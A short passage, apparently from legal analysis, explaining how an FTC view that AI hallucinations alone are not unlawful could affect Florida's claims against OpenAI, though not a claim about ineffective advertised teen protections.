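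A change in federal policy can also affect cases in state courts, because Florida's statute gives weight to the FTC's interpretations. If the FTC finalizes its view that hallucinations alone don't violate the law, OpenAI could cite that view against Florida's claims about wrong answers, but not against a claim that the company advertised protections for teenagers that didn't work.
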